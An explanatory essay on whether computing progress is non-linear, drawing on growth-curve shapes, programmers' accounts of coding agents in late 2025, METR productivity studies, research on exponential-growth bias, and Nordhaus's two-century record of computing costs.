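# Is computing progress non-linear? What past gains say about near-term AI capability

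## What it means for computing progress to be non-linear

Progress in computing is growth in what computers can do and in how cheaply they do it. It is linear if each year adds the same amount as the year before, and non-linear if the yearly gain changes. Under Moore's law, chipmakers fit twice as many transistors on a chip roughly every two years. This is non-linear because each doubling adds as many transistors as a chip held before it.

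People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to improve abruptly within a few years often point to computing's past, when machines quickly went from barely doing a task to doing it well. Others accept the same history but expect steadier growth or a levelling off. The two groups disagree partly about facts and partly because "non-linear" covers several kinds of growth that lead to very different outcomes.

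### The argument from the history of computing

In its simplest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Computing has repeatedly gained capability faster than people expected.
2. AI depends on computing.
3. Therefore AI may gain capability just as abruptly in the near future.

The classic statement is by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who contrasted an "intuitive linear" view of technology with a "historical exponential" one in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that even well-informed people assume the present pace will continue, because a short stretch of an exponential curve is almost straight and recent experience dominates memory. Early doublings are too small to notice, so the technology later seems to appear suddenly. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the same case with newer data. It takes a measure of AI capability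 that has doubled about every seven months and extends the trend for six years, or roughly ten doublings, which it presents as AI systems more than 1,000 times as capable as today's.

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) presents a different version of the argument. A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do omitted question answering, programming and mathematics, all of which had become prominent abilities by 2025. Erdil infers that many more abilities will appear suddenly over the next decade, and that extending present trends will miss them. For tasks that AI already does passably, Erdil thinks extending the trend is often the more reliable way to predict the pace of improvement. Kurzweil and Erdil thus use the same argument to give forecasters opposite advice, since Kurzweil tells them to trust the curve once they have the right one, and Erdil tells them to expect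 abilities that no existing curve includes.

The argument also has gaps. The first premise is partly about people's expectations. Anyone who expects a straight line will find every exponential surprising until they learn to expect doublings. A long run of surprises could therefore come from bad forecasting alone, with no irregularity in the technology. The conclusion also depends on a premise that usually goes unstated, which is that whatever produced the earlier gains is still at work in AI and acts on the abilities people care about. Even then, the conclusion is only that an abrupt gain may happen, and a useful forecast has to indicate roughly how likely such a gain is and how large.

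### Four shapes of growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. Its doubling time describes it completely. The amounts added keep getting larger, but the process stays the same from year to year. As long as that holds, extrapolation (forecasting by extending a past trend) works well.

A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of growth, without any single large step. For example, Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) reports that the computation used to train AI models doubled roughly every two years from 1950 to 2010, and has doubled roughly every six months since. The rate can also keep changing. If AI speeds up AI research, the growth rate may rise with the quantity that is growing, which is called hyperbolic growth. Mathematically, such a curve reaches infinity at a finite date, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that limiting conditions bring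 the growth rate down long before then.

A jump is a single step that puts a measure far ahead of its earlier trend. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the earlier rate of progress would have taken to produce the same gain. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks.) On the group's chart of chess program ratings, a step in 2007 comes to a bit over five years. AI Impacts does not count a feedback loop as a jump in the strict sense, because each step is only a little faster than the last, but a fast enough loop would look much like a jump to an observer.

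AI Impacts also excludes measures that start from zero. The first scooter of a new brand raises the number of those scooters from zero to one, which by this standard is infinitely many years of progress. The exclusion is sensible, but it matters here because people tend to remember when computers become able to do something they could not do at all before. AI Impacts replies that if a new ability were important, some broader measure with a longer history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump as well.

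An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, so it is hard to recognise from early data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) say in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that data alone cannot in general rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau. A series of S-curves can also add up to something that looks exponential. Kurzweil holds that each method of computing follows an S-curve and that overall growth continues because a new method takes over as the old one nears its limit. Ge and colleagues describe a similar mechanism, in which separate technologies multiply one another's effects and each new one sustains growth as the last one fades. They are more cautious than Kurzweil, concluding that exponential growth ends when new technologies stop arriving. Kurzweil had counted at least four such transitions in computing by 2001, which is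 real evidence for his view but a short record.

Real data can combine these shapes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) set out eight candidate curves for recent AI progress, one of which allowed for a jump and a change of slope at the same time.

### A worked example

Suppose some measure of capability stands at 1 today and doubles every year. It reaches 8 after three years and 64 after six. Now suppose a breakthrough today multiplies the measure by eight, after which the old rate resumes. Or suppose there is no breakthrough, but the measure doubles every six months from today. The last column below shows an S-curve that starts growing at almost the old rate and has a ceiling of 100.

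| Years from now | Steady doubling | Eightfold jump, then old rate | Doubling every six months | S-curve with ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 64 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 | 39 |

If a forecaster who knows the old trend takes one new reading at year three and gets 64, progress is eight times what the trend implied. But the jump and the faster doubling both give 64 at year three, so the forecaster cannot tell which happened. By year six the two forecasts differ eightfold, with 512 for the jump and 4,096 for the faster doubling. A reading at year one would have distinguished them, because the jump gives 16 and the faster doubling gives 4.

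The difference is easier to see in years than in multiples. An eightfold jump puts the measure permanently three years ahead of the old trend. With the faster doubling, the lead keeps growing, from three years at year three to six at year six. At year three, the S-curve is still within 10% of the steady doubling, a gap that few real measurements are precise enough to detect. By year ten, the steady doubling has passed 1,000, while the S-curve has only reached about 91.

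People who follow AI often face this problem. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that one strong result is a single data point, and that an unusually large and unrepeatable increase in computing power might explain it. Whether progress is gradual also affects which evidence is worth collecting. Grace (2015) observed that the rate at which AI systems improve is valuable information if progress is gradual, but much less informative if it is abrupt and uneven.

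### Why the same history looks smooth or sudden

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000) rather than the equal additions of an ordinary chart (10, 20, 30). Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A change of slope appears as a bend in the line. A jump appears as a vertical step, after which the line continues at a higher level, parallel to its earlier path. An S-curve starts straight and then flattens.

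Kurzweil's example is the internet. During the 1980s it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected machines in two years, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years, which everyone noticed. Both are fourfold increases, so they have the same height on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary chart the earlier rise is a thousandth as tall as the later one, so the internet appears to grow suddenly after years of almost no growth. Kurzweil concluded that the explosion had been predictable from the exponential trend.

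Both charts are valid. The logarithmic scale is better for judging whether a trend has changed. The ordinary scale is closer to what people experienced, since sixty million new machines change daily life in a way that sixty thousand do not. But growth can look sudden on an ordinary chart, and readers can mistake that for a jump.

The size of a true jump also depends on the choice of scale. According to Grace, the power of a given weight of explosive doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then more than eleven times with the first nuclear weapons. That jump equals about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate if progress is counted in doublings, but several million years if it is counted in equal increments.

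### Inputs, outputs and effects

A curve can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. The inputs to a computing system are chips, money, electricity and, for AI, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These inputs are fairly easy to count, and they are growing fast. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that tracks such figures, put the growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year.

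Outputs are what the machine can do. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems, are the usual way to measure them. Most attention goes to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, but definitions of the term vary. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* defines them as the models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. Training compute is an input, so a small model with a very clever design could be among the most capable in the world and still not qualify.

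Outputs are harder to measure than inputs. A benchmark score cannot go above 100%, so scores must rise more slowly near the top even if the underlying ability is growing as fast as ever, and the test itself produces an S-curve. Researchers have therefore built measures that cover a wider range of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one score per model. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. AI progress looks roughly linear on the ECI but exponential in time horizons. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that these are essentially the same trend on different axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

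The essay draws a comparison with temperature, where two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The ECI's zero is also arbitrary (GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI reset the scale), so a doubling of the ECI would be meaningless. Time horizons do have a true zero, so one can meaningfully be twice another. But a system that handles tasks 1,000 times as long is "1,000 times as capable" only if capability is proportional to task length, which the chart can't establish.

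Effects are the resulting changes in the world, such as who uses the system, what they pay for it, and which jobs change. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking effects directly because they are generally more meaningful, though they are slower to appear and harder to measure. Effects can also be abrupt when outputs are not. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records no jump worth more than ten years of progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. Yet during that fairly regular climb, the programs overtook the best human players, and a computer became able to beat the world champion.

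Computing is an input to AI, so non-linear growth in computing does not by itself establish non-linear growth in AI capability. Kurzweil himself called brain-scale hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human levels of ability, since the software was still to come. *From AGI to ASI* allows that exponential growth in computing resources might produce linear growth in AI capability, exponential growth, or anything in between.

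### Which evidence bears on which premise

People's memories of computers and the long records of hardware and software are evidence about whether computing has outrun expectations. People mostly remember the effects of computing, while hardware records measure inputs, so the two can disagree without either being false. Experiments on AI models of different sizes and measurements of frontier models can show whether more computation makes AI more capable, and the shape of the curve relating the two. Predictions of future progress from past progress can draw on case studies of other technologies, which indicate how common jumps are, and on statistical tests of extrapolation, the record of earlier forecasts, and models of what makes a trend speed up or stall.

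## Personal experience of change in computing

John Walker wrote a first program in 1967 and co-founded the design-software company Autodesk in 1982. *Fifty Years of Programming and Moore's Law* (Walker, 2017) compares the machine that ran that program, a Univac 1107 that served a whole university, with a 2017 laptop. The laptop had 250,000 times as much memory and 12,000 times the clock rate.

### A career with a benchmark

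In 1980 Walker wrote a small program that traces rays of light through lenses, and he then timed it on one machine after another. He had a commercial reason to do so, because Autodesk designed products that were too demanding for its customers' computers and counted on faster machines reaching the market by the time the products were ready. He could judge how close those machines were from the program's running time, which closely predicted how fast a computer would run AutoCAD, the company's drawing software.

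| Machine and software | Running time (seconds) | Speed-up over the first row |
|---|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT, Microsoft BASIC, 1984 | 3,290 | 1 |
| IBM PC/AT, C language, 1984 | 2,132 | 1.5 |
| Microsoft QuickBASIC | 404 | 8 |
| C with an added arithmetic chip | 165 | 20 |
| Intel 80486, end of the 1980s | 1.56 | about 2,100 |
| Laptop, 2017 | 0.00862 | about 382,000 |

A speed-up of 382,000 is about 18.5 doublings, or one every 1.8 years over 33 years, which is slightly faster than Moore's law. Some of the gain came from software, since the first row used a slow version of BASIC and Microsoft's later version was eight times faster. But starting from the 1984 run in C lengthens the doubling time only a little, because a factor of 1.5 is a bit over half a doubling out of more than eighteen.

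Progress was less even than the average suggests. About 11 of the doublings came before 1990, at a rate of one every six months or so. The other 7.5 took about 28 years, or 3.7 years each. In at least one large step, adding a chip for arithmetic and a compiler that used it cut the running time in C by a factor of 13. Part of the later slowdown reflects how Walker measured. In the 2010s chipmakers found it hard to raise clock rates, so they put several processors on each chip, but a program running on one processor can't use the others. When Walker spread the work over a server with 64 processors, the time fell to 0.00027 seconds. That figure gives a doubling time of about 2.2 years after 1990, although a 64-processor server isn't really the successor to a desktop PC.

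Walker nonetheless concluded that computing had been extraordinarily smooth. He could not think of another technology with so long a run of steady progress. He wrote that technologies usually advance "in a herky-jerky fashion", with plateaus between bursts. His example was aviation, where jet engines brought a burst of progress but airliners in 2017 flew no faster than the Boeing 707 of 1957. His account therefore counts against citing a lifetime in computing as a reason to expect jumps in AI.

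His verdict that progress was smooth doesn't quite match his own timings, which show progress on his benchmark slowing by a factor of seven over his career. The likely reason is that he based the verdict on a chart of transistors per chip from 1971 to 2011, which is very nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Transistor counts are an input, while the time a program takes to run is an output. Still, he is a careful observer and had the numbers in the same essay, which is a reason to be cautious about how other people remember the shape of progress without numbers.

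Walker also made forecasts for the 2020s. He assumed that computing power would double every two years from 2020, making machines 32 times faster by 2030, and he expected brute-force computing to produce advances without any breakthrough in algorithms. Reliable translation, including of live speech, would be commonplace. Question-answering systems would begin to displace the lower tier of doctors and lawyers. Self-driving cars would be common enough to give people less reason to own a car, and airliners would fly themselves while each human pilot supervised eight or more flights.

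With three years of the decade left, translation between major languages is routine, and people ask chatbots medical and legal questions every day, though automated clinics have not replaced general practitioners. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but most people who had a car still have one. Airliners still have pilots. All of these forecasts rested on the same factor of 32, so it can't explain why some came true and others did not. Those that came true did so through new kinds of neural network running mostly in data centres, not by the route Walker described. He was right that more computing power would bring new abilities, but he could not tell from the curve which ones would come or when.

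### What programmers reported in late 2025

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects programs with little supervision. Around the end of 2025, many experienced programmers reported that coding agents had suddenly become good. Simon Willison, co-creator of the web framework Django, wrote on 4 January 2026 that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, felt like an inflection point. Willison (2026) described models improving gradually until they crossed "an invisible capability line" and could solve much harder coding problems.

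Others adopted the name. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) gives November 2025 a key place in the history of AI-assisted programming. It quotes another programmer, Adam Tornhill, who had written code by hand for almost four decades and wrote his last lines at some point in late 2025, without noticing at the time. Max Woolf, until then a sceptic about coding agents, went further than Willison. In a post collected in *10 posts tagged "november-2025-inflection"* (Willison, 2026), Woolf called Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better at coding than models released months earlier.

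The most striking account comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, because he spoke publicly both before and after he changed his mind about agents. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about ten years. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that in November he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and that in December the proportions were reversed. He called it the biggest change to his way of working in roughly two decades of programming. By February 2026 he was saying, in a passage that Willison reposted, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

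The reversal is real but narrower than it sounds. Willison noted in an October 2025 post on *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy was using "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern. Coding agents still did not meet that standard in December. Karpathy himself complained that they built on wrong assumptions without checking and failed to ask for clarification. In the October interview, he had also called the earlier agents extremely impressive and said he used them daily. Within four months, he remembered a tool he had used for a fifth of his code as one that basically didn't work. His retelling sharpened the contrast, as probably happens in many accounts of sudden change.

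Witnesses also disagree about when the change came. Ronacher (2025), in *A Year Of Vibes*, dates it to about June 2025, before any of the November models existed. levon003 (2026), in *My personal tipping point*, dates it to the week of 12 to 16 January 2026. Chris Wellons, in *2026 has been the most pivotal year in my career*, says it came after he moved in February from an employer years behind in adopting AI to one that encouraged it, so his date partly reflects a change of job. Developers who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* described a slow transformation over the previous year that outsiders had only just noticed.

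Accounts differ even on which models came out in November. Fowler and Willison, in his January post, both include GPT-5.2, although it came out in December, and Willison names GPT-5.1 instead on a later page. These slips are small, but they suggest that people settled on "November" partly by agreeing with one another. Fowler also attributes the clustering to the Christmas break, which gave busy programmers a couple of weeks to try the new models. A holiday like this can lead many people to notice progress at the same time, even if the progress itself was spread out.

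### How a small improvement can change everything for a user

In Willison's explanation, models can improve gradually and still cross the threshold at which a tool becomes worth using. Walker had built a company on the same idea. Personal computers got faster throughout the early 1980s, but AutoCAD became fully useful only when the PC/AT and similar machines arrived in 1984.

A simple calculation shows how sharp the effect can be. Suppose a job takes a programmer an hour by hand. Briefing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes, and if the agent fails, the programmer still has to do the job by hand. With a success rate of *p*, using the agent takes 20 + 60 × (1 − *p*) minutes on average, which is less than 60 once *p* exceeds one third. If the success rate rises by two percentage points a month, then in the month it goes from 32% to 34%, the average time falls from 60.8 minutes to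 59.6. A programmer who cares only about time will switch from never using the agent to always using it after that small improvement.

Switching saves less than half a minute at first, so someone who has changed their whole way of working may be hardly any faster than before. The large savings come later, if the success rate keeps rising. At an 80% success rate, the job takes 32 minutes.

Real jobs differ in difficulty, though, and each has its own break-even point, so steady improvement should move jobs to the agent a few at a time. Karpathy's swing from 20% to 80% in a few weeks is consistent with steady improvement only if most of his jobs had nearly the same break-even point, or if using an agent for some jobs got him into the habit of using it for others. Otherwise the models must have improved by a larger step than usual. His testimony is therefore some evidence of a larger step, but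 it can't be used to estimate the size. AI companies also deliver progress in separate releases, so users would feel steps even if the underlying trend were smooth. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that in June 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, called the company's new Claude Fable 5 the biggest step he had felt since Opus 4.5. Cherny has an obvious interest in saying so, but his remark also fits a pattern in which every strong release feels like a sharp change from earlier models.

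In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) describes using early access to Opus 4.5 heavily for two days on one of his projects. The model did most of the work across 20 sets of changes. When his access expired with the job unfinished, he switched back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and carried on "at the same pace". He concluded that he could not distinguish the models using his tasks, not that they were equal, and regretted that he had run out of problems just beyond the reach of current models.

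Six weeks later Willison was calling the same release an inflection point. The two statements are compatible if the older model could already handle that weekend's work and the new one was better mainly at harder jobs he had not yet tried. On that explanation, how much improvement a programmer perceives depends on which tasks they attempt. Woolf, who kept giving Opus 4.5 and its successors projects that would have taken him months, saw an enormous difference. Willison noticed none in his side-by-side comparison, though he made it while both models were fresh in his mind.

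### How people misjudge exponential growth

Psychologists have studied for half a century how people perceive exponential growth, and their results give another reason to distrust impressions of speed. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive guess at its value five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold each year, so the best answer is 22,026, as Timmers and Wagenaar point out in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*.

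Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) summarise people's guesses with a simple rule in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. When a series grew as *e*^(*bx*), where *x* counts the years and *b* sets the speed, people also extended it at a constant growth rate, but they replaced *b* with a smaller value, typically less than a fifth of it. In the pollution example *b* is 1. Someone who used a fifth of that would multiply the index by 1.22 a year and reach about 400, which is 55 times too low. Even a straight line that repeated the last year's increase of 93 would reach 613.

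As the 1978 title indicates, giving people more of the series did not help. This matters for veterans of computing, who claim authority because they have seen more of the curve. In the 1977 experiments, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made much smaller errors when the series was reversed so that the numbers fell, and about a quarter of them matched the statistically correct answer. People may therefore judge progress better from the falling cost of a computation than from the rising speed of a machine.

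The bias affects memory as well as prediction. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a March 2020 study in which people estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average answers lay close to a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. People who remember a steady trend this way can sincerely believe that a sudden change has just happened.

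The errors persist when money is involved. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines exponential growth bias as the tendency to treat exponential functions as linear when judging them intuitively. The paper uses household surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked for the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then the interest rate that total implied. Someone who answers $1,200 may well say 20%. The true rate is about 35% a year, because the borrower repays some of the debt each month and owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other characteristics. This correlation can't prove that the bias caused the borrowing, but it shows that the error also occurs outside laboratory puzzles.

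Exponential-growth bias does not affect everyone equally. In *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, Levy and Tasoff classed about a third of a representative US sample as fully biased, and showing them a simple graph made no difference. Their laboratory experiment in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (2017) found that people were also too confident in their answers. Knowing about the bias does little to protect people from it. In an experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83% and 91% of people who had to estimate case numbers expected others to guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. Stating growth as a doubling time rather than a daily percentage reduced the error.

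Karpathy may still have been right about whether agents could do his work, because he was reporting what a tool did rather than extending a series of numbers. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about the value of expert intuition, set out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* when to trust it. The environment must be regular enough to contain learnable patterns, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition can be trusted.

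A programmer judging whether an agent has finished today's job meets both conditions fairly well, because they can check whether the program runs, but a forecast of the next decade of AI meets neither. Karpathy said in October that his ten-year figure came from a general intuition formed over about 15 years in the field. In that time he had seen perhaps two or three shifts that changed the whole field, and those are very few cases for learning how often such shifts come.

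### Feeling faster and being faster

Programmers might expect to be good at judging how much time AI saves them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had known for five years on average. They listed the tasks in advance and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

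Before starting the tasks, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine-learning specialists did no better, predicting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers had logged their own hours for each task, so their records included the slowdown. But they had no comparison, because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without. They therefore lacked the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, even though every developer knew the work intimately.

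Becker and colleagues limit their result to skilled people working on mature code they knew well, using the tools of early 2025. It does not imply that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would slow the same developers down. The estimate is imprecise because the trial had 16 developers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. The gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is more important here. If experienced developers could mistake a slowdown for a speed-up, feeling much faster in December 2025 doesn't by itself establish that anyone was faster.

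METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the returning developers' task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For the new developers, the estimated saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considers the data unreliable, and both intervals include no effect, but the estimates would mean that the returning developers went from losing time to saving it within about a year.

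The developers had come to depend on AI, which spoiled the study's design. More of them refused to take part because they would have to do half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. AI probably helps most with the missing people and tasks, so the true saving is probably larger than the estimates. Other developers ran several agents at once and could no longer say how long any one task took.

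The experiment largely failed to measure speed, but it is better evidence about AI use than most testimony because it records what people did. Developers turned down paid work on projects of their own choosing rather than program without AI half the time. In early 2025 METR had recruited developers for the same kind of study without this difficulty.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked about speed and value separately, because a programmer can use AI to quickly build something of little value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much as without AI. This fits Karpathy's account that the main effect was doing more things, many of which would not have been worth the effort before.

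There are good reasons to discount the numbers. METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the resulting work for two of them, and it judged their claims exaggerated.

Respondents put the effect of AI on the value of their work at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Although they remembered a gain of 0.7 over the past year, they expected only 0.5 in the next. Repeating the past year's percentage growth would have given about 3.1. They may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, for instance because checking the agents' work takes up more and more of the day. But Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment would also lead us to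 expect a forecast below even a straight line.

In METR's newest study design, nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. The group with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back the jobs that suited AI best, because the task was fixed, and they had no reason to refuse to take part, since both groups had AI.

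This is much closer to a measurement of progress than anything a programmer can report from memory, but it is a single pilot on one task with an unusually clear score. Two models give only one difference, so METR would have to test a series of models on the same task to learn the shape of the growth.

Programmers' accounts from late 2025 are therefore most reliable as evidence of how they used AI. Many programmers, with different employers and habits, handed over most of their coding to agents within a few months of one another, and METR's trouble with recruitment shows the same change without relying on anyone's memory or estimates. The programmers had no special knowledge of whether the models themselves were improving faster, but they may have been living through a real acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment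 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate draws on scores of successive models, including unreleased ones that no programmer outside the company had tried.

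## Records of hardware cost and speed since the nineteenth century

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares the performance and cost of 253 computing devices and of calculation by hand from 1850 to 2006.

### How Nordhaus put a price on calculation

Nordhaus measured machines against people. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has a computing power of one. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a 2001 version of the study counted in standard operations, each a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications. The roboticist Hans Moravec had devised a formula for this:

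computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. It is about 16 seconds for the person with a computing power of one. The numerator represents the information each operation handles, so a machine with more memory or longer numbers scores higher at the same speed.

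No single test suits both a clerk and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several. For machines from before the Second World War he used addition time, because almost all commercial machines then only added. If a machine could not multiply, he assumed that its operator would multiply by repeated addition. For machines from the war until about 1975 he used a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation had calibrated on real applications, and for later machines he used benchmark programs. Reference machines link the scales. The VAX 11-780, for example, is conventionally rated at one million instructions per second, and Nordhaus put its performance at about 150 million times that of a person.

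Small errors at each link could add up over such a chain. To check for this, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times as powerful by the chained index, so the two measures agree closely, at least for arithmetic.

Nordhaus estimated the cost of a calculation by spreading the price of each machine over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and adding running costs. He then divided the result separately by the general price level, to get the cost in constant dollars, and by wages, to get it in hours of labour. Computing improved between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold, depending on the measure. The cost in constant dollars fell about 7 trillion-fold. The cost in hours of labour fell about ten times further, because wages rose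 about tenfold relative to prices.

A 7 trillion-fold gain over 156 years is about 43 doublings, or one every 3.7 years on average. Hardly any period in the record had that growth rate.

### The break around 1945

Nordhaus estimated a logarithmic growth rate for each decade after 1945. The table shows these rates converted to ordinary annual percentages.

| Period | Yearly growth in computing power per dollar | Doubling time |
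|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

Before the Second World War, the fastest machines were 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine was six times as fast as the same clerk without one. As late as 1946, in a contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. The best-fitting date for the break in the trend is 1944, although the data aren't enough to firmly distinguish it from neighbouring years.

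The regression behind the table can't show whether the break was a jump, because it fits straight lines joined end to end, which allows changes in slope but not sudden jumps. Nordhaus's median figures for each period are more informative. Between the machines of 1900–1939 and those of the 1940s, about 24 years apart on average, median speed rose 94-fold. That would have taken more than a century at the average pace since hand calculation, roughly 4% a year. The median cost of a calculation fell only 3.6-fold, which would have taken a little under 60 years at its own earlier pace. Dividing the gain in speed by the fall in cost suggests that an hour on a typical 1940s machine cost about 26 times as much as an hour on its predecessors.

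Costs then fell more than thirtyfold in the nine years or so to the typical machine of the 1950s. (Nordhaus's table gives a 1950s cost a hundred times higher than this implies, but his growth rates show that it must be a misprint.) At the break, therefore, speed jumped and then grew faster, while the main change in cost was that it began to fall faster. The early data are poor. Nordhaus considered only 12 of his 32 technologies from before 1940 reasonably reliable, and estimates for early machines differed by as much as a factor of three. An error of that size could explain most of the 3.6-fold fall in cost, but not the 94-fold rise in speed.

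The later changes in growth rate are harder to date. AI Impacts reports that in the 2001 version, computing power per dollar grew by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by about 80% a year after 1980. In the 2007 regression, the slow period is instead the decade after 1975. Nordhaus left open when and why the slowdown happened. Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are clearly significant in the regression, and each slowdown, taken alone, could be noise.

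### Moore's two predictions

The fast growth Nordhaus found began two decades before Moore's law. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, reasoned that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects ruin so many of the larger chips that the cost per component rises again. At any time, therefore, a certain number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put this number at 50 and observed that it had been doubling every year. He expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years and reach 65,000 by 1975.

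The Computer History Museum's *1965* says Moore drew his trend line through five points. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings over the following decade instead of the ten he predicted, so his thousandfold extrapolation was off by only a factor of two.

Moore's second prediction, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), was that growth would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade. He split the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into three factors. Larger chips had contributed a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from better design, which had filled the space once wasted on isolating and connecting components. He expected the slowdown because he thought better design could add at most another factor of four, though he saw no obstacle to larger chips or finer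 lines in the near future.

This rate nearly follows from his numbers. Chip size and line width together had accounted for about 9.3 of the 16 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore could not have predicted the slowdown from the curve alone, but he knew what had produced the growth and which source was running out.

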